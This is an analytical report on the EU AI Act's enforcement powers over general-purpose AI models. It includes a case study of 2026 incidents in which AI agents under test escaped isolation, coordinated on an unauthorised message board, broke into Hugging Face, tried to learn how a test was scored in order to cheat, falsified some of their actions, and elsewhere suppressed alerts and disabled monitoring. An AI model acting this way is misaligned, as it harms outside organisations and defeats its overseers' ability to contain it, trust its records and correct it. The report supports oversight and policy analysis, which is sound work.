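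User privacy is the strongest objection to opening the logs, which may contain people's medical histories and confessions. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive material on site, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. The summaries would protect users, but relying on them is risky. In Treutlein's experiment, the automated summary left out the evidence against two saboteurs. A safer compromise would be for software to search the logs and remove names before a vetted investigator reads a sample of the original conversations.

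Vetting outsiders does not make them independent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors would befriend the people they were judging. The NTSB also works alongside the companies it investigates, but it limits that risk by writing its analysis alone.

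Amodei would also let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo and Edwards doubt that this distinction would hold in practice. A regulator entitled to read the unredacted report could check each redaction without making the information public.

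## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models, 2024 to August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to an AI model's weights and anything else the provider's employees can see. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their products.

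The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models come from the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. Providers of these models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. GPT-4o is one of these older models.

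*Enforcement of the AI Act*, by the European Parliament researcher Marcelin (2026), describes a hybrid system in which the member states and the Commission share enforcement. The Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose AI models, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the finished products that people use.

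According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all model providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

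These are legal duties, so the Commission will usually be looking for a breach rather than a defect. Systemic risk is the Act's closest concept to a defect, but the term covers only risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely. A model that told people with asthma to wait a day would probably not pose a systemic risk in this sense, even if many people asked it.

### How a case can start

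A company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company must give its name and reasons, and the Commission promises to handle the complaint confidentially. However, the accused provider can obtain access to the file when it defends itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Few small companies will want to accuse a supplier their product depends on.

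Ordinary users cannot complain this way. They can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which takes complaints about AI systems but not about breaches of the rules for models. A European could therefore complain about ChatGPT but not about the model behind it, a distinction few users will understand.

People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and the AI Office can ask them questions without learning their names. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected these whistleblowers against retaliation.

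The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) says an alert needs the support of a simple majority, so 31 experts must agree if all 60 seats are filled. This requirement protects providers from alerts based on one expert's suspicion, but reaching a majority could take weeks.

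The Commission "may" then use its powers, but it does not have to answer the alert or meet a deadline. NHTSA, by contrast, must grant or deny a petition from any car owner, though it often does so late.

### Talking before ordering

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It has held these dialogues since 2025. The Act also allows a more formal "structured dialogue" before the Commission demands information, model access or changes.

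Ayres and Braithwaite would approve of starting with persuasion, and a provider's engineers can often explain an odd result faster than an outside tester. But neither kind of dialogue has a time limit, and outsiders may never learn that one took place. NHTSA's informal talks with manufacturers had the same weaknesses.

The Commission also treats companies differently according to whether they have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), signatories can expect more trust, while companies that have not signed, such as Meta, can expect more information requests. This is a sensible way to ration staff time, but a signature is not evidence that a model is safe.

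### Documents, tests and orders

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must explain its purpose, list what the provider has to send, set a deadline, which the Commission chooses case by case, and warn of fines for misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first requests after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026.

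Christoph had suggested sending a routine request to every signatory of the Code, so that the Office would have a baseline before anything went wrong. That might have spared the Office the problem the FDA had with Tavneos, when it did not know what to ask for.

The next step is an evaluation, in which the Commission or its experts test the model. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows an evaluation to check compliance, if the Commission first finds the provider's documents insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which requires no such finding. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Act sets no time limit for this consultation.

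*Article 93* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Article sets no such condition for a recall, although a recall is much harsher. A court would probably still want strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

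A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Both sides save time, but the public gets no finding about what was wrong. This is still better than NHTSA's closures of the Tesla braking and Smart Summon cases, which left Tesla with no continuing obligation.

*Article 101* in the European Commission's text sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion.

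The same maximum fine applies to breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access and ignoring a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, but the Article does not contain one. A single maximum is good design, because a provider with something to hide would refuse a test if the fine for refusing were lower than the fine for failing. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

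Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them. A provider that has already refused access may therefore lose little by refusing for another month.

| Step | What the Commission needs | Provider's time limit | Commission's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alert | A majority of the panel | – | None |
| Dialogue | Nothing | None | None |
| Information request | A stated purpose | Set in each request | None |
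| Evaluation | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | Set in each request | None |
| Interim measure | Urgency and an apparent breach | Set in each order | None |
| Requested measure | Necessity; for risk reduction, a prior evaluation | Set in each request | None |
| Fine | Preliminary findings, then the provider's reply | At least 21 days to reply | Five years, which can extend to ten or more |

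### What evaluators can see

The Act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Commission set out the remaining details in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted on 20 July 2026, four months after publishing a draft.

Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for access to a model through an API or internally, and for access to its source code, its weights and the computers that host it. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while the model is answering. The Commission may receive every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Its decision requesting access must specify the type of access and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the test. Evaluators would not normally need the weights to count dangerous answers, for instance.

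The Commission can also set minimum speeds. Without them, a provider could technically comply while giving access too slow to be useful. At ten prompts a minute, sending 100,000 prompts would take almost a week.

A provider may have to switch off any logging that would record the regulator's tests, because its engineers could otherwise use the logs to train the model to pass those particular tests. Casper and colleagues saw this weakness in audits that rely on prompts.

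Providers have a reasonable objection to turning off the logs, because they also use them to detect theft. If someone copied the weights during an evaluation, the leak would be harder to trace. The regulation therefore permits the order only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Turning off the logs also does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

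The regulation's list does not mention users' conversations or training data, but the Commission could demand both under Article 91 if it needed them to assess compliance. Its authority to conduct interviews is less clear. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the AI Act's rules on models, unlike the Digital Services Act, do not directly let the Commission interview staff or inspect offices. When enforcement began, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission reserved the right to interview AI companies' employees. Its clearest authority to do so comes from separate rules on AI systems, which the EU amended in July.

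### Choosing the experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep information confidential and maintain adequate security.

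A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an evaluator, but the Commission must take it into account. That leniency is probably unavoidable, because the few people who can test the most advanced models have often done so for the companies that make them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even smaller than the AI Office's staff.

A provider can object to an expert, but the regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This high threshold makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging the experts, but it also leaves the provider with little protection against a mildly biased expert.

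### Interim measures

The regulation's most important addition is a power for the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission can use this power when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market.

For this, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach. That standard is low enough to meet in the first weeks of an investigation. The FAA did not need a breach to ground the 737-9 MAX, but the Commission would have to name a duty that the provider seemed to have broken. That should seldom be difficult for the most advanced models, since the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad. For a smaller model whose provider had filed all its paperwork, there might be no breach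 to allege.

The regulation also does not limit how long an interim measure can last or require the Commission to open proceedings soon afterwards. By contrast, when a European country suspends a drug, the EMA's timetable leads to a decision in a little over three months.

The power may also be vulnerable in court. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, but its articles on models do not mention interim measures. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that its regulation only explains how to do so quickly. That reading would also help it fine providers that refuse interim orders, because Article 101 allows fines for refusing a measure "requested under Article 93" and does not mention interim orders separately.

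### How a provider can defend itself

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. It can ask for more time, but the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. By comparison, NHTSA gave Tesla four extensions on a single information request.

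The provider can see the file only after it receives the findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal papers and its correspondence with other authorities. They may not pass on what they read, and they must tell the Commission if they join the provider or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the three years after it. These rules matter because AI researchers often move between rival companies.

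Orrick notes that providers have a right to be heard before the Commission requests measures under Article 93, except in an emergency. The EU's general law on product safety checks, which the Act applies to model providers, gives them at least 10 working days to be heard.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work, if the provider's information was wrong, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground suits AI well because a decision that cleared a model need not protect the provider after a major update.

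The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each information request, access request, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court does not count. As long as the evidence survives, a provider therefore can't avoid a fine by withdrawing the model. The articles on models give the Commission no explicit power to order a provider to keep old versions, which is a serious omission.

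### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act has two sets of rules on reporting serious incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of the most advanced models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that have signed it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this separate duty.

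| Incident | High-risk system (Article 73) | Most advanced models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | No specific deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | A complete report after an incomplete one, with no date | Every four weeks while unresolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |

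The reporting deadline under Article 73 runs from when the provider learns of the incident, while the Code's runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. Under the Code, as under the FAA's 24-hour rule, a company does not miss the deadline by being slow to make that connection. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has only the general duty to report without undue delay.

Article 73 also requires the regulator to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. While investigating an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. If a rule like this had covered Tesla's driving software, NHTSA would at least have heard about each relevant change in advance.

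For now this is mostly theory, because the EU has postponed the rules that define high-risk systems.

### The separate ladder for AI systems

Under Article 79 of the Act, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority can provisionally ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The ban stands if nobody objects within three months, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions. If there is an objection, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited system.

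Article 82 is the closest the Act comes to a true defect power, because it lets an authority order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act's rules but is still dangerous.

Many of the best-known products are outside the national authorities' jurisdiction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, made the AI Office the sole supervisor, from July 2026, of most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It leaves some systems with national authorities, including those in regulated products such as medical devices.

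The AI Office has stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises than over models. Article 75a lets it enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices, with help from the police if necessary. It can order a company to preserve all the data and documents the Office needs to judge compliance. It can also make a company that breaks the rules pay the costs of the investigation.

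The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, that would be up to €5 million a day, far more than NHTSA can impose for a violation.

For a provider such as OpenAI, which makes both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office may be able to use its powers over one to fill gaps in its powers over the other. It could order the company to preserve records about ChatGPT and test the underlying model under Article 92. However, the new law lets the Office use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. The law's preamble says that information collected under the Digital Services Act can be used to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. The Commission's team investigating Grok could hold documents that the AI Office would have to request again.

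The inspection power also applies only within the EU. Most leading developers keep their main research teams in the United States, so officials who inspected an office in Dublin might find salespeople and lawyers but few of the engineers who trained the model.

A national authority that suspects one of these systems can ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office must reply within four months, saying that it will act or explaining why it will not. An earlier draft of the law would have required the Office to open a case whenever it had reasonable suspicion. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, negotiators made this optional.

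### What the delay leaves uncovered

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were both behind schedule, so companies would have faced duties without clear instructions for meeting them. The delay was defensible for that reason, but it leaves regulators with fewer duties to enforce.

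If OpenAI had offered ChatGPT Health in Europe in 2026, the AI Office could have checked whether it told users that they were talking to an AI, but the Act would have given the Office little basis for acting on the asthma advice. That basis may be stronger after December 2027, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients. OpenAI could still argue that it did not intend a general health chatbot for that purpose.

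Grok's images show how much a specific rule can help. The Digital Omnibus added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on placing on the market AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images of real people or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as any system that lacks reasonable safeguards from its provider and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

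That is close to a defect test, because an investigator can repeat the request, record the result and compare the safeguards with the best available elsewhere. Breaking one of the Act's prohibitions can lead to a fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

### Testing a model before release

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models a company is using only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market (Springlex, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*). Complaints from other companies can likewise concern only models already on the EU market.

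The Act nevertheless requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they are developing one of the most advanced models. Signatories to the Code also promise to assess a model's risks before release and to send the AI Office a report on them, generally by the release date. The Office may therefore know that a model is coming, but it is much less clear that it can demand to test the model before release.

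The interim power to prevent a model "from being made available on the market" suggests that the Commission expects to be able to stop a release. A provider could argue that its unreleased model falls outside the definition and so cannot be regulated yet. The Commission's position is stronger if the new model updates one already on the market, because the provider's existing duties continue. Its position is weakest for a model that a company uses only internally, although such a model could still escape its test environment or help to attack someone else.

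Voluntary access may be enough to resolve some cases. Anthropic has agreed to provide model access after discussions with European authorities, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, expanding oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. But the regulator most needs access when a test becomes inconvenient for the provider, and the provider can withdraw voluntary access at that point.

### Missing deadlines and limited staff

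Almost every deadline in the enforcement process for general-purpose models applies to the provider. The Commission has no fixed time to answer an expert alert, end a dialogue, finish an evaluation, issue preliminary findings or decide a case after the provider replies. Its record under the Digital Services Act suggests that it will open cases quickly but take a long time to finish them. Christoph notes that the Commission began proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect but fined nobody in the first year.

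A short deadline for the final decision could force the Commission to decide before it understands the model, and a court might then annul the decision. That is a good reason not to set one, but it hardly applies to a deadline for answering the scientific panel, because that reply need only say whether the AI Office will investigate. The Office must already give national authorities such a reply within four months.

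Staff numbers may matter more than any deadline. McNeil reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph, writing in May before that announcement, called the Office significantly underresourced and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising models by 2030.

If the 38 new staff only evaluated models, they could form seven teams of five. At three months per evaluation, the teams could complete 28 a year, which might be enough for the few companies that make the most advanced models. But the Office must also review incident reports, answer whistleblowers, hold its dialogues and now supervise chatbots and the AI in the largest platforms. The Digital Omnibus entitles it to "adequate resources", but only within the EU's ordinary budget process, which does not guarantee a particular number of staff.

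## The first investigations of AI agents' break-ins, July to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its enforcement powers began. Six weeks earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Most of the agents that broke in ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so it was unclear whether any regulator had power over the test.

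### From the break-in to the lawsuit

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Instead, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

| Day | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 2 | 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 5 | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
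| 10 | 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 18 | 29 July | Outside researchers from METR start work at OpenAI |
| 25 | 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the incident at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 44 | 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests, and Alabama announces a subpoena |
| 46 | 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 81 | 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
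| 128 | 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it went public, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI's public admission (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026) came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

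OpenAI also notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, as Euractiv had reported by late August. The date of the notice does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's deadline of five days after a company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

The first official demands for information came on day 44. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". Earlier in August, a coalition of states had written to OpenAI. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, the states believed that the company's failure to ensure safety posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm".

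Even so, no regulator appears to have restricted OpenAI's tests; the company did that itself. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) describes a two-week halt to the development and testing of OpenAI's advanced models. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company also promised to slow development while it overhauled its research systems. The halt probably reduced the risk, but OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to start again. The FAA, by contrast, set the conditions under which each grounded 737-9 MAX could fly.

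In separate incidents that summer, one of Anthropic's recent models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office has also asked about these incidents, but California is suing only OpenAI.

### What an invited investigator could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, to study how its agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That amount is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for their lowest level of audit.

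The researchers drew mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board, which OpenAI had not authorised, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined partly because they were inclined to help one another.

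Hugging Face had concluded that the intruders wanted the answers to the test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the way the instructions require, which led agents given those tasks to look for ways to cheat.

The agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Aviation investigators rarely face this problem because aircraft don't alter their own flight recordings. An AI regulator would want records stored where the agents under investigation couldn't change them.

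More access changed what METR understood. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a broader set of 1,196. They learned only on that last visit that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

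METR is unusually frank about the limits of its inquiry:

- OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. Agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after that.
- The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the company's own investigation and fixes.
- METR could not run the unreleased model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.
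- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets and cut some details of how the unreleased model was trained.
- The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception.

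METR also acknowledged worrying that harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. It stands by its conclusions, but says the worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with legal powers has less reason to worry about this because it depends less on invitations.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. OpenAI nearly met this standard for transcripts and interviews but did not provide the unreleased model or its training data. A regulator with the right powers could demand both, choose its own questions, check whether the fixes worked, interview reluctant staff and penalise false answers.

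The invited inquiry was much faster, however. METR published its findings two days after the AI Office sent its first requests, and OpenAI released its own account the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both and listed matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

### The AI Office's first requests

The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler adds that companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not reply to a simple request, the Commission can send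 a second one, and the company risks a fine for silence only after that.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. The AI Office had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. It wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
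- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. It therefore first used the new powers both to respond to the break-ins and to check paperwork.

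*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the requests had gone to providers around the world. One question in them was whether the providers' models run in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen promised "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, again without naming any.

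Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. These requests cover the same topics as the letters of 24 August, but it is unclear whether they are those letters or later ones. The Office's judgement does not by itself allow it to test a model for compliance, because the judgement concerned voluntary documents rather than answers to formal requests.

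The Office is also dealing with other incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, after a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. The Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI did report another incident, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, in which its agents took over a dormant German website in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

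By 5 December, 103 days after the first requests, the Commission did not appear to have announced an evaluation, formal proceedings or a fine against either company.

### Does the AI Act cover a test inside a company?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the Act, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. On this view, only providers of models already on the market must report serious incidents. Küsters calls the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent accident investigations cover test flights.

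DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology companies, takes the opposite view. It argues that OpenAI had a duty to secure GPT-5.6 Sol and to report serious incidents, because the model was involved and OpenAI already offered it in Europe. This argument is weaker because only about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR, and OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test. But it still has force, because 5% of 700 attackers is about 35 agents, which would have been a serious incident on their own.

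Article 55's duties on systemic risk give the Commission another argument, because they extend to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That wording would mean little if everything a company did before release were exempt. OpenAI could answer that the duties cover only the development of models that a provider later sells, and that it never intended to sell this one.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real computers, but this is only weak support for applying the exclusion, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test whose isolation failed.

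A company may also use an unreleased model for its own work, which is harder to describe as testing. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says it is uncertain whether the Act covers general-purpose models used only within a company.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the July incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. This seems the best reading, because a released model took part in July, which gives the Commission a basis for holding OpenAI to the reporting duty. If every agent had run on the research model, the exemption would have been much harder to overcome. OpenAI's notice to the EU fits this reading, although a cautious company might send one without accepting that it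 had to.

The AI Office did not need to settle the dispute before writing to companies, because its questions about security, evaluators and monitoring also apply to models already on sale. The exemption would matter more if the Office tried to fine OpenAI over the test or demanded access to the unreleased model.

### California's lawsuit

California avoided the question of when a model becomes a product by relying on general laws about business conduct and public safety. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, which Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced in September. He sued 47 days after serving the subpoena.

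The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing their safeguards and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. California argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The state does not have to prove that any model is defective or that OpenAI broke a law written for AI.

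Much depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable". The state has useful evidence from OpenAI's presentation at Black Hat where, according to Küsters, staff said the company had found the agents' message board, reset it and closed the weaknesses behind it, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days. The break-in came after that. OpenAI can reply that warnings are hard to spot among millions of transcripts, and Küsters agrees. That would explain why the company found the board late, but not why it failed to contain the agents afterwards.

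The nuisance claim has a different weakness, which is that the attack may not have injured a whole community. It hit one company, and Hugging Face reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. California therefore points to other incidents, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases of health information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

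That number is the clearest gain so far from a compulsory investigation. METR could not have found it, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the wider pattern of incidents. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR, by contrast, had received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within 18 days.

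The state's account is one-sided, but it is not surprising that OpenAI would treat METR and the attorney general differently. OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report, and METR could not sue. Anything OpenAI gives the attorney general may become evidence against the company. The NTSB reduces this problem because its reports can't be used in suits for damages, but California offers no similar protection.

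The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools than the subpoena. Through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, the state can demand internal documents, require sworn written answers, and question employees and executives under oath. It could also ask to inspect data or test the deactivated model, though OpenAI would probably object that this would be dangerous and expose trade secrets. A judge can order the company to comply and punish it if it refuses.

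California normally gives a party 30 days to answer written discovery demands, but disputes over them can last for months. A judge can also keep evidence confidential, so the public might learn less from discovery than it did from METR.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger and give up any profits from the practices. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers the same way. The orders may matter more than the penalties, since they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

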